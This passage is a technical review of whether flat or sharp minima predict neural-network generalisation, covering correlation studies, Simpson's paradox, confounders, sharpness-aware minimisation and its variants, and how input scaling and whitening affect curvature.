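For the last column, Jiang and colleagues computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over all seven settings, to identify measures that score well for a trivial reason. A measure that detected depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would have a τ of 0.36 over all networks, but an average of only 0.11. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network, scores barely above 0.36 over all networks, but its average is higher than 0.11, which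 shows that it captures more than depth.

The most successful measure is close to the one that Keskar and colleagues used. It is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, each in proportion to its size, before training error reaches 10%. The shorter that distance, the sharper the network. Its τ of 0.48 means that the sharper network had the larger gap in about 74% of pairs. τ was highest when only depth (0.82), step size (0.76) or weight decay (0.74) changed, and lowest when only dropout did (0.15).

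Even a very good measure could not score close to 1, because many of the networks had nearly equal gaps. To show this, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. That ranking scored 0.71 over all networks and 0.49 on the average. For changes to a single setting, sharpness was therefore about as informative as a slightly noisy measurement of the gap.

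Sharpness did less well in a second test. Jiang and colleagues measured how much it helps to predict which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of their settings are already known. In the least favourable case, sharpness removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty. This was still the highest figure for any sharpness measure, and about the same as the figure for the true gap with five points of noise added.

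### The worst case instead of the average

An average can hide settings in which a measure always fails. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, so each pair gave 100 comparisons. A measure's error on a pair was the weighted share of comparisons in which it predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap. Its robust error was its highest error on any pair.

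One study tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had a robust error of 100%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This means that for at least one change, each measure was wrong with every combination of seeds.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would narrow the gap, but the effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well when depth went from three to four but failed completely when it went from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On the house-number images alone, some measures were fairly reliable for 90% of the changes.

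Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference in gap was smaller than the random variation between runs, which Jiang and colleagues had not done. This mattered most for pairs of configurations that differed only in width, of which 328 out of 4,000 remained. The discarded pairs had no reliable difference to predict, so a measure's score on them would have been mostly luck.

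The two studies disagree even on averages. When depth changed on CIFAR-10, no measure in the second study did much better than a coin flip, while the best sharpness measure in the first was correct about 91% of the time. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two studies trained different networks. For example, most networks in the earlier study used dropout, and none of theirs did. How well sharpness appears to predict the gap therefore depends on which networks researchers train.

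The worst-case standard is so strict that a measure right for 99 changes and always wrong for one gets the same score as a measure that is always wrong. Sharpness fails this test, which rules it out as a complete theory of generalisation, but a measure can fail and still be useful within a known range of settings.

### Vision transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 on larger networks, using adaptive sharpness, which stays the same when the layers are rescaled. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, because changing either would change the loss surface.

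Their first group was 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on whether they normalised the outputs to remove the effect of confidence. These networks may not have fitted their training data fully, so ranking them by the generalisation gap could give a different order from ranking them by test error.

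They next studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. Researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) each version differently on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest test error. On images from other sources, such as sketches, the flatter versions were consistently worse. The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed varied. The copies were about equally good on the original test, so sharpness had little to predict. On one harder set of sentences, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but τ was no higher than 0.04.

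The reason could have been the architecture, the larger data sets, or training that stopped short of a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks with the same augmentation, sharpness had a strong positive correlation with test error. When they pooled the groups, the correlation τ was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

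They used a simple model to show why one measure may never work everywhere. The output is Σuᵢvᵢxᵢ, so each input has an effective weight βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. For whitened inputs and a suitable scaling of the weights, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Compare two solutions with three inputs:

| Effective weights | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
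|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The first solution is flatter by one measure and the second by the other. A low sum is the better sign of good generalisation if the correct outputs depend on only a few inputs, and a low maximum is better if they depend on all the inputs about equally. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a problem with few relevant inputs, the sum had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss. They could choose the appropriate measure because they knew what the correct solution looked like, which nobody knows for photographs or text.

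### When pooling reverses a correlation

A correlation can be perfect within every group of networks and still reverse when the groups are combined. Suppose that three training recipes use different amounts of augmentation, and that each has three networks, trained with large, medium and small steps (again, the figures are invented):

| Recipe | Sharpness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Little augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 21, 22 |
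| Some augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 14, 15, 16 |
| Much augmentation | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 9, 10 |

Within each recipe, the sharper network in every pair has the larger gap, so τ is 1. These comparisons account for only 9 of the 36 pairs among the nine networks. In the other 27, which compare networks from different recipes, the sharper network has the smaller gap. The pooled τ is therefore (9 − 27)/36 = −0.5, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

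Both correlations are correct. Preferring the flattest network makes sense when choosing a step size for a fixed recipe, but not when choosing between recipes. The average that Jiang and colleagues used would be zero here, because τ is 1 when only the step size changes and −1 when only the recipe does. The worst-case test would give an error of 100% and show that changing the recipe causes it.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found Simpson's paradox in networks from a public contest to predict generalisation, though they did not study sharpness. One of their measures was an exponent that describes the distribution of eigenvalues computed from each weight matrix. In 54 networks trained on house numbers, the exponent fell as test accuracy rose among networks of the same depth, but rose with test accuracy when they pooled the depths.

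### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive sharpness may have failed on transformers because it removes too few symmetries, according to *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), which points to the matrix symmetries of attention layers. The paper's measure, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point, as Miyagawa's version of the trace does. It then takes the highest loss within a given distance, measured along the shortest curved paths through the space of these points rather than along straight lines through weight space.

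Without its correction for the bending of the paths, the measure reduces to existing forms of adaptive sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues found that they needed this correction to recover a correlation with generalisation. With it, they report stronger correlations on large vision transformers and language models than any others they knew of. The weak results on transformers in 2023 therefore do not prove that the shape of the loss is irrelevant for transformers. But Jiang and colleagues also found a strong correlation in one collection of models in 2019, before the worst-case test.

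For convolutional networks, a measure from March 2026 illustrates the same problem. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapted relative flatness to the last layer of networks that average their features over the whole image before classifying it. For these networks they derived an exact formula, so there is no need to estimate the Hessian by random sampling. For one image, their measure is

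‖φ‖² Σ ‖kₜ‖² pₜ(1 − pₜ)

where φ is the averaged input to the layer, kₜ is the filter for class t and pₜ is the predicted probability of that class. As with relative flatness, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

Taleghani and colleagues fine-tuned 84 copies of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, step sizes, batch sizes and seeds. The Spearman correlation between the sharpness measure and the generalisation gap in loss was 0.76. The Pearson correlation was 0.58, so a straight line through the data explained only 34% of the variation in the gap. The Spearman correlation was only 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16. They describe the relationship as consistent across architectures, which is hard to accept for VGG-16, where the measure explained less than 1% of the variation.

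Their augmentation experiment is a real example of what the invented recipes showed. They trained 20 residual networks with each of four recipes. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the generalisation gap is essentially the test error.

| Augmentation | Mean sharpness | Mean gap (points) | Spearman correlation within recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 26.5 | 0.58 |
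| Crops and flips | 4.33 | 17.9 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 17.8 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 19.4 | 0.73 |

AutoAugment applies a learned set of image transformations, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Within each recipe, sharper networks had larger gaps, and Taleghani and colleagues emphasise these positive correlations. The 0.58 for the networks without augmentation is doubtful because, according to an appendix, those networks were too similar to one another for a meaningful regression. Across the four recipes, the networks without augmentation were the flattest but had by far the largest gap, so anyone using sharpness to choose a recipe would have picked the worst one.

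Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested such measures more broadly by looking for small changes in training that alter the measure but leave test error almost the same. For a 50-layer residual network trained on pictures of clothing, the path norm was around 100,000 with SGD on small training sets and around 0.1 after a switch to Adam with the same step size. Cutting Adam's step size tenfold brought the path norm back to 100,000 or more. Test error changed very little throughout.

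A PAC-Bayes measure of the kind that had done fairly well in 2019 was much steadier, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the network's test error on the three was very different. Andriushchenko and colleagues would not expect sharpness to track differences between datasets, since they compare networks only on the same data. But a measure that doesn't track these differences cannot explain why some data are harder to learn than others.

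Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. The bound ranked the three data sets correctly and fell with the test error as the training set grew. This probability resembles the total volume of good solutions more than the flatness of any one of them. It does not depend on the optimiser or the step size, so it cannot explain why one training method generalises better than another on the same data.

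### Why correlation does not establish a cause

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a correlation between sharpness and the gap could arise. Changing a training setting might flatten the minimum, which might then narrow the gap. Or the setting might change both sharpness and the gap, with flatness having no effect on the gap. The ranking of the networks could be the same in both cases. A factor that affects both quantities is a confounder, and three are especially important here.

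The step size affects both sharpness and generalisation, which confounds the correlation between them. Larger steps lead to flatter minima, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also correlates with the step size. When a residual network is trained from random weights, larger steps also tend to improve test accuracy, so flatter networks tend to generalise better. When CLIP is fine-tuned, large steps damage the features it learned in pretraining, so the flatter networks are less accurate on images from other sources. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on whether large steps help, which is easier to explain if sharpness mainly reflects the step size. Varying the batch size or momentum as well does not fully remove the confounding, because these settings also change the amount of noise in SGD.

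Another confounder is the loss at which training stops. With cross-entropy, curvature falls as the network becomes more confident, so a network can look flatter just because it has trained further. If all networks train for the same number of epochs, some fit the data more closely than others, and Jiang and colleagues found that training loss alone can then predict the gap well. They therefore stopped training at a fixed loss of 0.01. The final losses still varied slightly around this value, and even these small differences had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.15 with the gap.

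Taleghani and colleagues trained their 84 networks for a fixed 30 epochs, and their formula contains the confidence term pₜ(1 − pₜ), so their correlation may partly reflect how far training had progressed. Training length also complicates another of their experiments, which compared stopping when validation loss stopped improving with stopping when flatness stabilised. The first rule ended training after 40 epochs on average, with 79.7% test accuracy. The second did not take effect in any of the 40 runs, which all continued to the limit of 100 epochs and reached 81.6%. The networks that trained longer were both flatter and more accurate, but the longer training alone could explain the extra accuracy.

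Raw sharpness can also mislead because it depends on the size of the weights. In a network with normalisation layers, larger weights can give the same predictions with lower curvature. Zhang and Louis prove that two training runs that differ only in their schedules for step size and weight decay can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights grow far larger in one. The run with larger weights would have much lower raw sharpness, though both generalise equally well.

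However, weight size does not seem to explain Jiang and colleagues' results. They merged the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before measuring anything, and the norm of the weights correlated only weakly with the gap (τ = 0.07). Removing the norm from their sharpness bound made no significant difference.

Researchers can remove a known confounder by holding it fixed, but each setting they fix leaves fewer differences between networks to study. If all seven settings in the 2019 study were the same, only the random seed would still vary. Researchers can instead change sharpness directly by adding a penalty on it to the training loss. Jiang and colleagues warn that this test can also mislead, because the penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, and if ordinary training already tends to find flat minima, the penalty may have little effect even if flatness matters.

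## Does training that seeks flat minima improve generalisation?

If flat minima generalise better because they are flat, a training method that leads to flatter minima should narrow the generalisation gap. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known method of this kind. It often raises test accuracy on images, by up to a few percentage points, but lower sharpness does not seem to be the whole reason.

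### One step of SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a PAC-Bayes bound. It limits the expected loss to the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². They replace the second term with ordinary weight decay and train the network to lower the first:

minimise max L̂(w + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

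Finding the true maximum would require a search at every update, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Go back to w and make an ordinary update with the gradient from step 3.

Take a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(10a² + b²). At a = 0.3 and b = 4 the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.5, the uphill point is (0.6, 4.4), and the gradient there is (6, 4.4). If the step size is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights to (0, 3.6) and SAM moves them to (−0.3, 3.56). In a quadratic, SAM multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature h by

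1 + ρh/‖g‖

This factor is 2 in the steep direction here and 1.1 in the shallow one.

SAM therefore has trouble settling in a steep valley. If b is zero, SAM with these settings ends up jumping between a = 0.5 and a = −0.5 indefinitely. If a is zero instead, b jumps between about 0.026 and −0.026. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so the jumps can't reach a flatter region. In a real network the curvature varies, and the jumps probably push the weights towards flatter regions, much as the swings at the edge of stability do. SAM did reach flatter minima in a test by Foret and colleagues. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1 with SAM.

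### Gains at equal compute

SAM computes two gradients per update, so it needs about twice as much computation as SGD. Foret and colleagues allowed for this in their CIFAR experiments by also training the SGD networks for twice as many epochs and reporting the better result. SAM still had lower error in every comparison. A 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100 had 18.8% error with SGD and 16.5% with SAM, and the gain was about as large with stronger data augmentation. The gain was smallest for a network that was already heavily regularised, where error fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

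Their ImageNet results also allow a comparison at equal cost, because 100 epochs of SAM take about as much computation as 200 of SGD. These are the test errors:

| Network | SGD, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | SGD, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

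SAM was slightly worse than SGD for the smallest network at the lower budget, but better in the other five comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The largest differences arose partly because the two deeper networks overfitted when trained with SGD for 400 epochs. At the higher budget, SAM beat the better of the two SGD results by 0.9 to 1.8 points.

SAM helped most when training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and tested on correctly labelled images. SGD reached 68.8% accuracy, mixup 90.0% and SAM 93.4%.

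Later results with SAM have been somewhat more modest. *FAM* (Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues, 2023), which used another implementation of SAM with the original settings, reports lower accuracies than those originally published, both with and without SAM, although SAM still helped. Geiping and colleagues found no significant gain from SAM in their full-batch training.

Counting gradients can also understate training time. In the experiments of *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026), SAM reached 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs and 82.5% after 100. The paper's own method about matched the 100-epoch result with roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but in half the time. SAM was slower because it became numerically unstable in half precision, a faster but less exact form of arithmetic.

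SAM still generalises better than SGD for most convolutional image classifiers when both methods use the same compute. It is less clear whether this would hold after a full search over settings for both. Foret and colleagues checked that their SGD baselines matched or beat published results, which is a good standard but less thorough than retuning everything.

### Does SAM work by reducing sharpness?

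SAM departs from the bound that motivated it in ways that we would not expect to help. The exact gradient of its objective includes second-order terms, which Foret and colleagues dropped to speed up the computation. When they restored these terms in an early experiment, the results got worse.

SAM's performance also depends on how many examples it uses to compute each uphill step. The bound concerns the sharpness of the loss over the whole training set, but SAM computes a separate uphill step for each batch, or for each processor's share of a batch. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups of examples gave better generalisation, and that sharpness measured on smaller groups better predicted the generalisation gap. Adilova and colleagues note that the PAC-Bayes argument may therefore not explain why SAM works.

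Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined the explanation on a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and asked whether all of the flattest perfect fits generalise. They also trained networks using SAM with one example per batch, which earlier theory shows will favour perfect fits with a low trace if the steps are small. The answers depended on small details of the two-layer ReLU network:

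| Network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases in the hidden units | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without biases, the flattest fits have an expected squared error of at most about d/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples they need therefore grows only slightly faster than d, whereas a standard kernel method needs on the order of d² examples.

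To see why biases matter, suppose that only one hidden unit is active on a given example. Let s be its activation and v its output weight, so a perfect fit requires vs = y. The squared sensitivity of the output to the weights is then

v²(d + 1) + s² ≥ 2√(d + 1)·|y|

with equality when v and s are in the right proportion. The same lower limit holds when several units are active. For a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average of this quantity, so with d = 30 it cannot be below about 22.

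A network with four active units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, reaches this limit and is right on every input. But a network with one hidden unit per training example also reaches it. Each unit has a bias that keeps it inactive on everything except its own example, and the network outputs zero on all other inputs. After training on 100 examples, this network has learned nothing about the other billion or so possible inputs, yet it is exactly as flat as the four-unit network. This is an extreme form of the "neural shattering" that Liang and colleagues described. Without a bias, a unit is active on either x or −x, but not both, for every input x, so it responds to about half of all inputs and can't respond to just one.

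Wen and colleagues then trained the networks on 100 examples with d = 30. In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that solution generalised much worse and deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs.

The last row of the table covers simplified layer normalisation, which divides the hidden activations by their overall length. The flattest fits again include some that only memorise, but SAM still generalised almost perfectly. It must favour some equally flat solutions over others, and Wen and colleagues do not know why. Their problem is artificial, so the results can't show which of these cases is common in practice, but they do refute the idea that SAM generalises only where flatness guarantees it.

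### Results across 42 tasks

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM with ordinary training and with weight averaging on 42 tasks involving images, text and graphs. The averaging method, from Izmailov and colleagues, adds almost no computation. The largest gain was 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, from averaging the weights along SAM's path. Kaddour and colleagues give the largest loss as 0.3 points, although their results include one of 0.46. Most changes were well under a point.

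SAM did best on text, where it gave the highest score on seven of ten tasks. On graphs, averaging improved ten of twelve results, while SAM improved fewer than half. Which method worked better could also depend on the network's architecture. On one task of predicting citations between papers, SAM raised the score by 1.3 points in a network with one type of layer, while averaging made no real difference. With another type of layer, averaging raised the score by 1.2 points and SAM lowered it by 0.3.

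Measured sharpness does not account for this pattern. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, the median largest eigenvalue over training batches was 673 with ordinary training, 265 with averaging, 237 with SAM and 117 with both, and accuracy rose in the same order. But on a task of summarising computer code, averaging raised the score by 0.8 points while leaving the eigenvalue almost unchanged (16.8, against 16.7 for ordinary training). SAM reduced the eigenvalue to 11.3 but raised the score by only 0.6 points.

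Neither method helped a graph network that predicts the functions of proteins. Kaddour and colleagues plotted training and test loss along straight lines between the network's solutions and found that the two losses were lowest in quite different places. In this case, the losses did not have the similar shapes that the shifted-landscape argument for flatness assumes.

These comparisons tuned the settings specific to SAM and averaging, but took most shared settings, such as the step size, from earlier work that used ordinary training. Some of these shared settings may have suited SAM poorly. Tuning every setting separately for each method would have taken far too many runs.

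### Training away from flat minima

If flatness is necessary for generalisation, then preventing a network from reaching a flat minimum should make it generalise worse. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent evidence of this kind. It first examines grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to generalise. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness (for which higher values mean a sharper minimum) stayed high while the network memorised and fell steeply as it began to generalise.

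Both changes could have had a common cause, so the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards a high value of the measure. An 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 still fitted nearly all its training images, but its validation accuracy was about 60% instead of 78%. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, it was 38% instead of about 43%. Two small language models lost 6 and 8 points when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. When the researchers removed the term halfway through training, accuracy rose to the normal level, and this delayed improvement resembles grokking. For comparison, they discouraged neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class's features around a single point, and this did not reduce accuracy.

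This intervention acted on something close to sharpness and had a large effect. But when Han and colleagues removed the term, they also raised the step size three- to tenfold, depending on the network, and introduced weight decay. Either change may have contributed to the recovery.

The penalty itself causes a larger problem. It uses the upper bound on relative flatness that Opazo later criticised:

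‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σpₖ²)

To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of the features h at 1 and limited the length of W to 50 on CIFAR-10 and to 150 for the vision transformer. With ten equally likely classes the last factor is 0.9, so the highest possible value on CIFAR-10 is 2,250. Their network reached 2,210. It could only have done this by spreading its probability over all ten classes, even on training images that it classified correctly. The vision transformer came even closer to its maximum, reaching 22,213 out of 22,275. The penalty therefore made the networks sharp and also made their predictions extremely uncertain, and either effect could have reduced accuracy.

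The result was also less clear when the penalty was set to a tenth of its main strength. The measure stayed high throughout training, but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. This casts doubt on the word "necessary" in the title, and elsewhere the paper uses the more cautious "potentially necessary".

Encouraging flat minima seems to affect generalisation much less than discouraging them. Adilova and colleagues earlier penalised high values of the relative flatness measure in one layer, which added 20–40% to the training time, and reported better generalisation on several kinds of task. Han and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, write that encouraging flatter minima "does not substantially improve" generalisation. They think this is because SGD already tends to find minima that are flat enough, and suggest using relative flatness more to diagnose networks than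 to train them.

### Other definitions of sharpness

Perhaps SAM would do better if it reduced a different kind of sharpness. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. They divide each Hessian eigenvalue λᵢ of a layer by the trace T, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and compute their Rényi entropy:

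(1/(1 − q)) · ln Σ (λᵢ/T)^q

Here q is a positive number other than 1, usually 0.5 or 1.5. Rényi sharpness is the negative of this entropy. A layer with a thousand equal eigenvalues has a Rényi sharpness of −6.9, and one with a single nonzero eigenvalue has the highest possible value, 0.

Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels, so the measure stays the same. But it also ignores the overall size of the curvature, so a minimum with a thousand eigenvalues of 100 counts as no sharper than one with a thousand eigenvalues of 0.01, although the loss rises ten thousand times as fast around the first. The measure describes how uneven the eigenvalues are, and it is doubtful whether we should call that sharpness.

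The measure tracked the generalisation gap well. Among 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, its rank correlation τ with the gap was between 0.59 and 0.78 for individual layers, compared with at most 0.20 for the older measures. However, the researchers reported results for the value of q that gave the highest correlation in each case, which favours their measure.

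Their training method, RSAM, uses squared gradients instead of computing eigenvalues. Like SAM, it evaluates the gradient at a second point, found by moving the weights along the line of the gradient, and the two methods differ only in where they place that point. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network was 81.5% with SGD, 83.6% with SAM and 83.7% with RSAM, after equal numbers of epochs but not equal compute. The gain over SAM was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, where RSAM reached 63.3% and SAM 60.7%. Eigen-SAM, another variant, targets the largest eigenvalue more accurately than SAM does. It reached only 82.8% on CIFAR-100, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM works by lowering that eigenvalue.

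Work on language models uses the term even more loosely. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) modifies a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to a question and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The modified method gives less weight to tokens the model was unsure of, because these tend to produce large gradients. With this change, the score of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 0.42 to 0.63 on a set of logic puzzles, and average accuracy on questions that require search tools rose from 13.8% to 27.3%.

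These gains are large but provide little evidence about flat minima. Le and colleagues measure sharpness by the length of the gradient, which is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat. They justify this measure with a bound like the one behind SAM. The penalty in this bound grows with the number of weights, so for a model of this size the bound guarantees nothing without well over ten billion training examples. The gains may instead come from smaller gradients making reinforcement learning more stable.

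### Flatness and later changes to the weights

Flatness is more directly useful when the weights will be changed after training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million weights with SAM and with the usual optimiser, AdamW. SAM gave a similar or slightly higher loss on held-out text, so it did not improve generalisation in the ordinary sense. Its benefit appeared after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the original kind of text rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, so lower curvature in that direction means less forgetting. Fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on computer code raised this loss by about 0.1 after SAM pretraining and 0.5 after AdamW pretraining, with equal performance on the code.

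This does not depend on a link between curvature and performance on unseen data, because fine-tuning moves the weights. Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning and found that it was lower after SAM. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, and more so after longer pretraining.

They then applied SAM to a model with a billion weights for only the last 50 billion tokens of training, after 4 trillion tokens with the usual method. It scored slightly lower on average across benchmarks than a model finished with the usual method, 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 31% less of its earlier ability after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less after compression to 4 bits per weight. There was no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data. In a smaller test, using SAM for just the last tenth of training kept much of the advantage and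 added only about 10% to the computation. Larger step sizes, which need no extra computation per update, also reduced forgetting in the small models, even when they made the pretrained model worse.

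## How do scaling and whitening the inputs affect sharpness and generalisation?

Changing the units of the inputs can make a minimum thousands of times sharper without affecting any prediction. Whitening, which does more than change the units, speeds up training but often widens the generalisation gap, mainly because it changes the order in which a model learns the patterns in its data. Flatness does not seem to explain the wider gap.

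### Input scale and curvature

Take a linear model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, and halve the squared loss for convenience. The Hessian is then

H = (1/N) Σ xxᵀ

where the sum runs over the N training inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of features i and j, so H is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Neither the weights nor the labels appear in it. The curvature is therefore the same everywhere in weight space, and preprocessing the inputs changes it directly.

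Image files usually store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common first step is to divide by 255. Skipping this step makes every entry of H 255², or 65,025, times as large. Weights 255 times smaller then give the same predictions, so the minimum is 65,025 times as sharp but generalises exactly as well. If the initial weights are also 255 times smaller and the step size is 65,025 times smaller, the model makes the same predictions after every step of training. Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness do not change, because the smaller weights cancel the larger Hessian.

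Input scale affects sharpness less in deeper networks, where several layers can share the change in weights that compensates for it. In the two-weight network w₂·relu(w₁x), with one training example x = 1 and y = 1, the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2. Changing the input to x = 255 raises this to 510, an increase by a factor of 255, compared with 65,025 for a linear model with one weight.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the general rule for linear networks with K layers. They assume squared loss, whitened inputs and layers that share the work equally. If the network fits its data perfectly, the largest eigenvalue is

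K · a^(1/K) · b^(1−1/K)

where a and b are the largest eigenvalues of the second-moment matrices of the inputs and the labels. Multiplying the inputs by 255 therefore raises sharpness by a factor of 65,025 with one layer, 255 with two and 16 with four. If the labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, b is the share of examples in the largest class. With four layers, the minimum is about 3.3 times as sharp when half the examples belong to one class as when there are ten equal classes. This part of the rule is fragile. When Singh and colleagues used raw inputs instead of whitened ones, sharpness no longer varied consistently with the share of the largest class.

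Large pixel values are unlikely to have inflated the sharpness figures that Keskar and colleagues reported, even though they used their image data without any preprocessing, because they applied batch normalisation in all their layers. Multiplying the inputs by 255 multiplies the signals in the first layer by 255, but the normalisation divides that factor out, so the loss as a function of the weights hardly changes. In any case, their small-batch and large-batch networks had the same inputs.

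A network's sensitivity to its inputs depends on the choice of units, just as its sensitivity to its weights does. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh and colleagues consider judging a network by the gradient of its output with respect to the input, since a smooth function should generalise better. They point out that any invertible preprocessing, such as standardising or whitening, changes this gradient. A network that receives pixels between 0 and 1 has a gradient 255 times larger than an equivalent network that receives pixels between 0 and 255. These gradients are therefore comparable only when the inputs have the same units.

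### Standardising and whitening

Standardising subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the means removes one very steep direction, in which all the weights increase together. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if each averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the curvature in that direction is at least 768. By comparison, the variance of a single number on this scale is at most 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviations stops a feature with large units from dominating the rest.

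Standardised features can still be correlated. With two features and a correlation of 0.9, H has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The best fixed step size is 1, and each step of gradient descent then reduces the distance from the minimum by only 10% in each direction. Reducing it a hundredfold takes 44 steps. Whitening multiplies the inputs by a matrix M with

MᵀM = H⁻¹

The Hessian for the whitened inputs is the identity matrix, so the curvature is 1 in every direction and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step.

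More than one matrix M satisfies this equation. PCA whitening replaces the features with the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary, and gives each equal variance. ZCA whitening does the same, then rotates the result back to the original axes, so a whitened photograph is still recognisable.

In a deep network the Hessian changes during training, so no fixed transformation of the inputs can keep it equal to the identity. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe a common compromise, which is to normalise the signals that enter each block, as batch normalisation does. This is weaker than whitening because it leaves correlations in place, but it still helps training.

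*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that these layers can reduce sharpness by a factor of about 10²⁵ in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Performance on new data cannot improve by nearly that much, so such a reduction would presumably be mostly a change of scale, as with the pixels.

### What whitening hides from a network

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) show in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening can also harm generalisation. Their theorem covers any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians of equal variance. The later layers can have any form.

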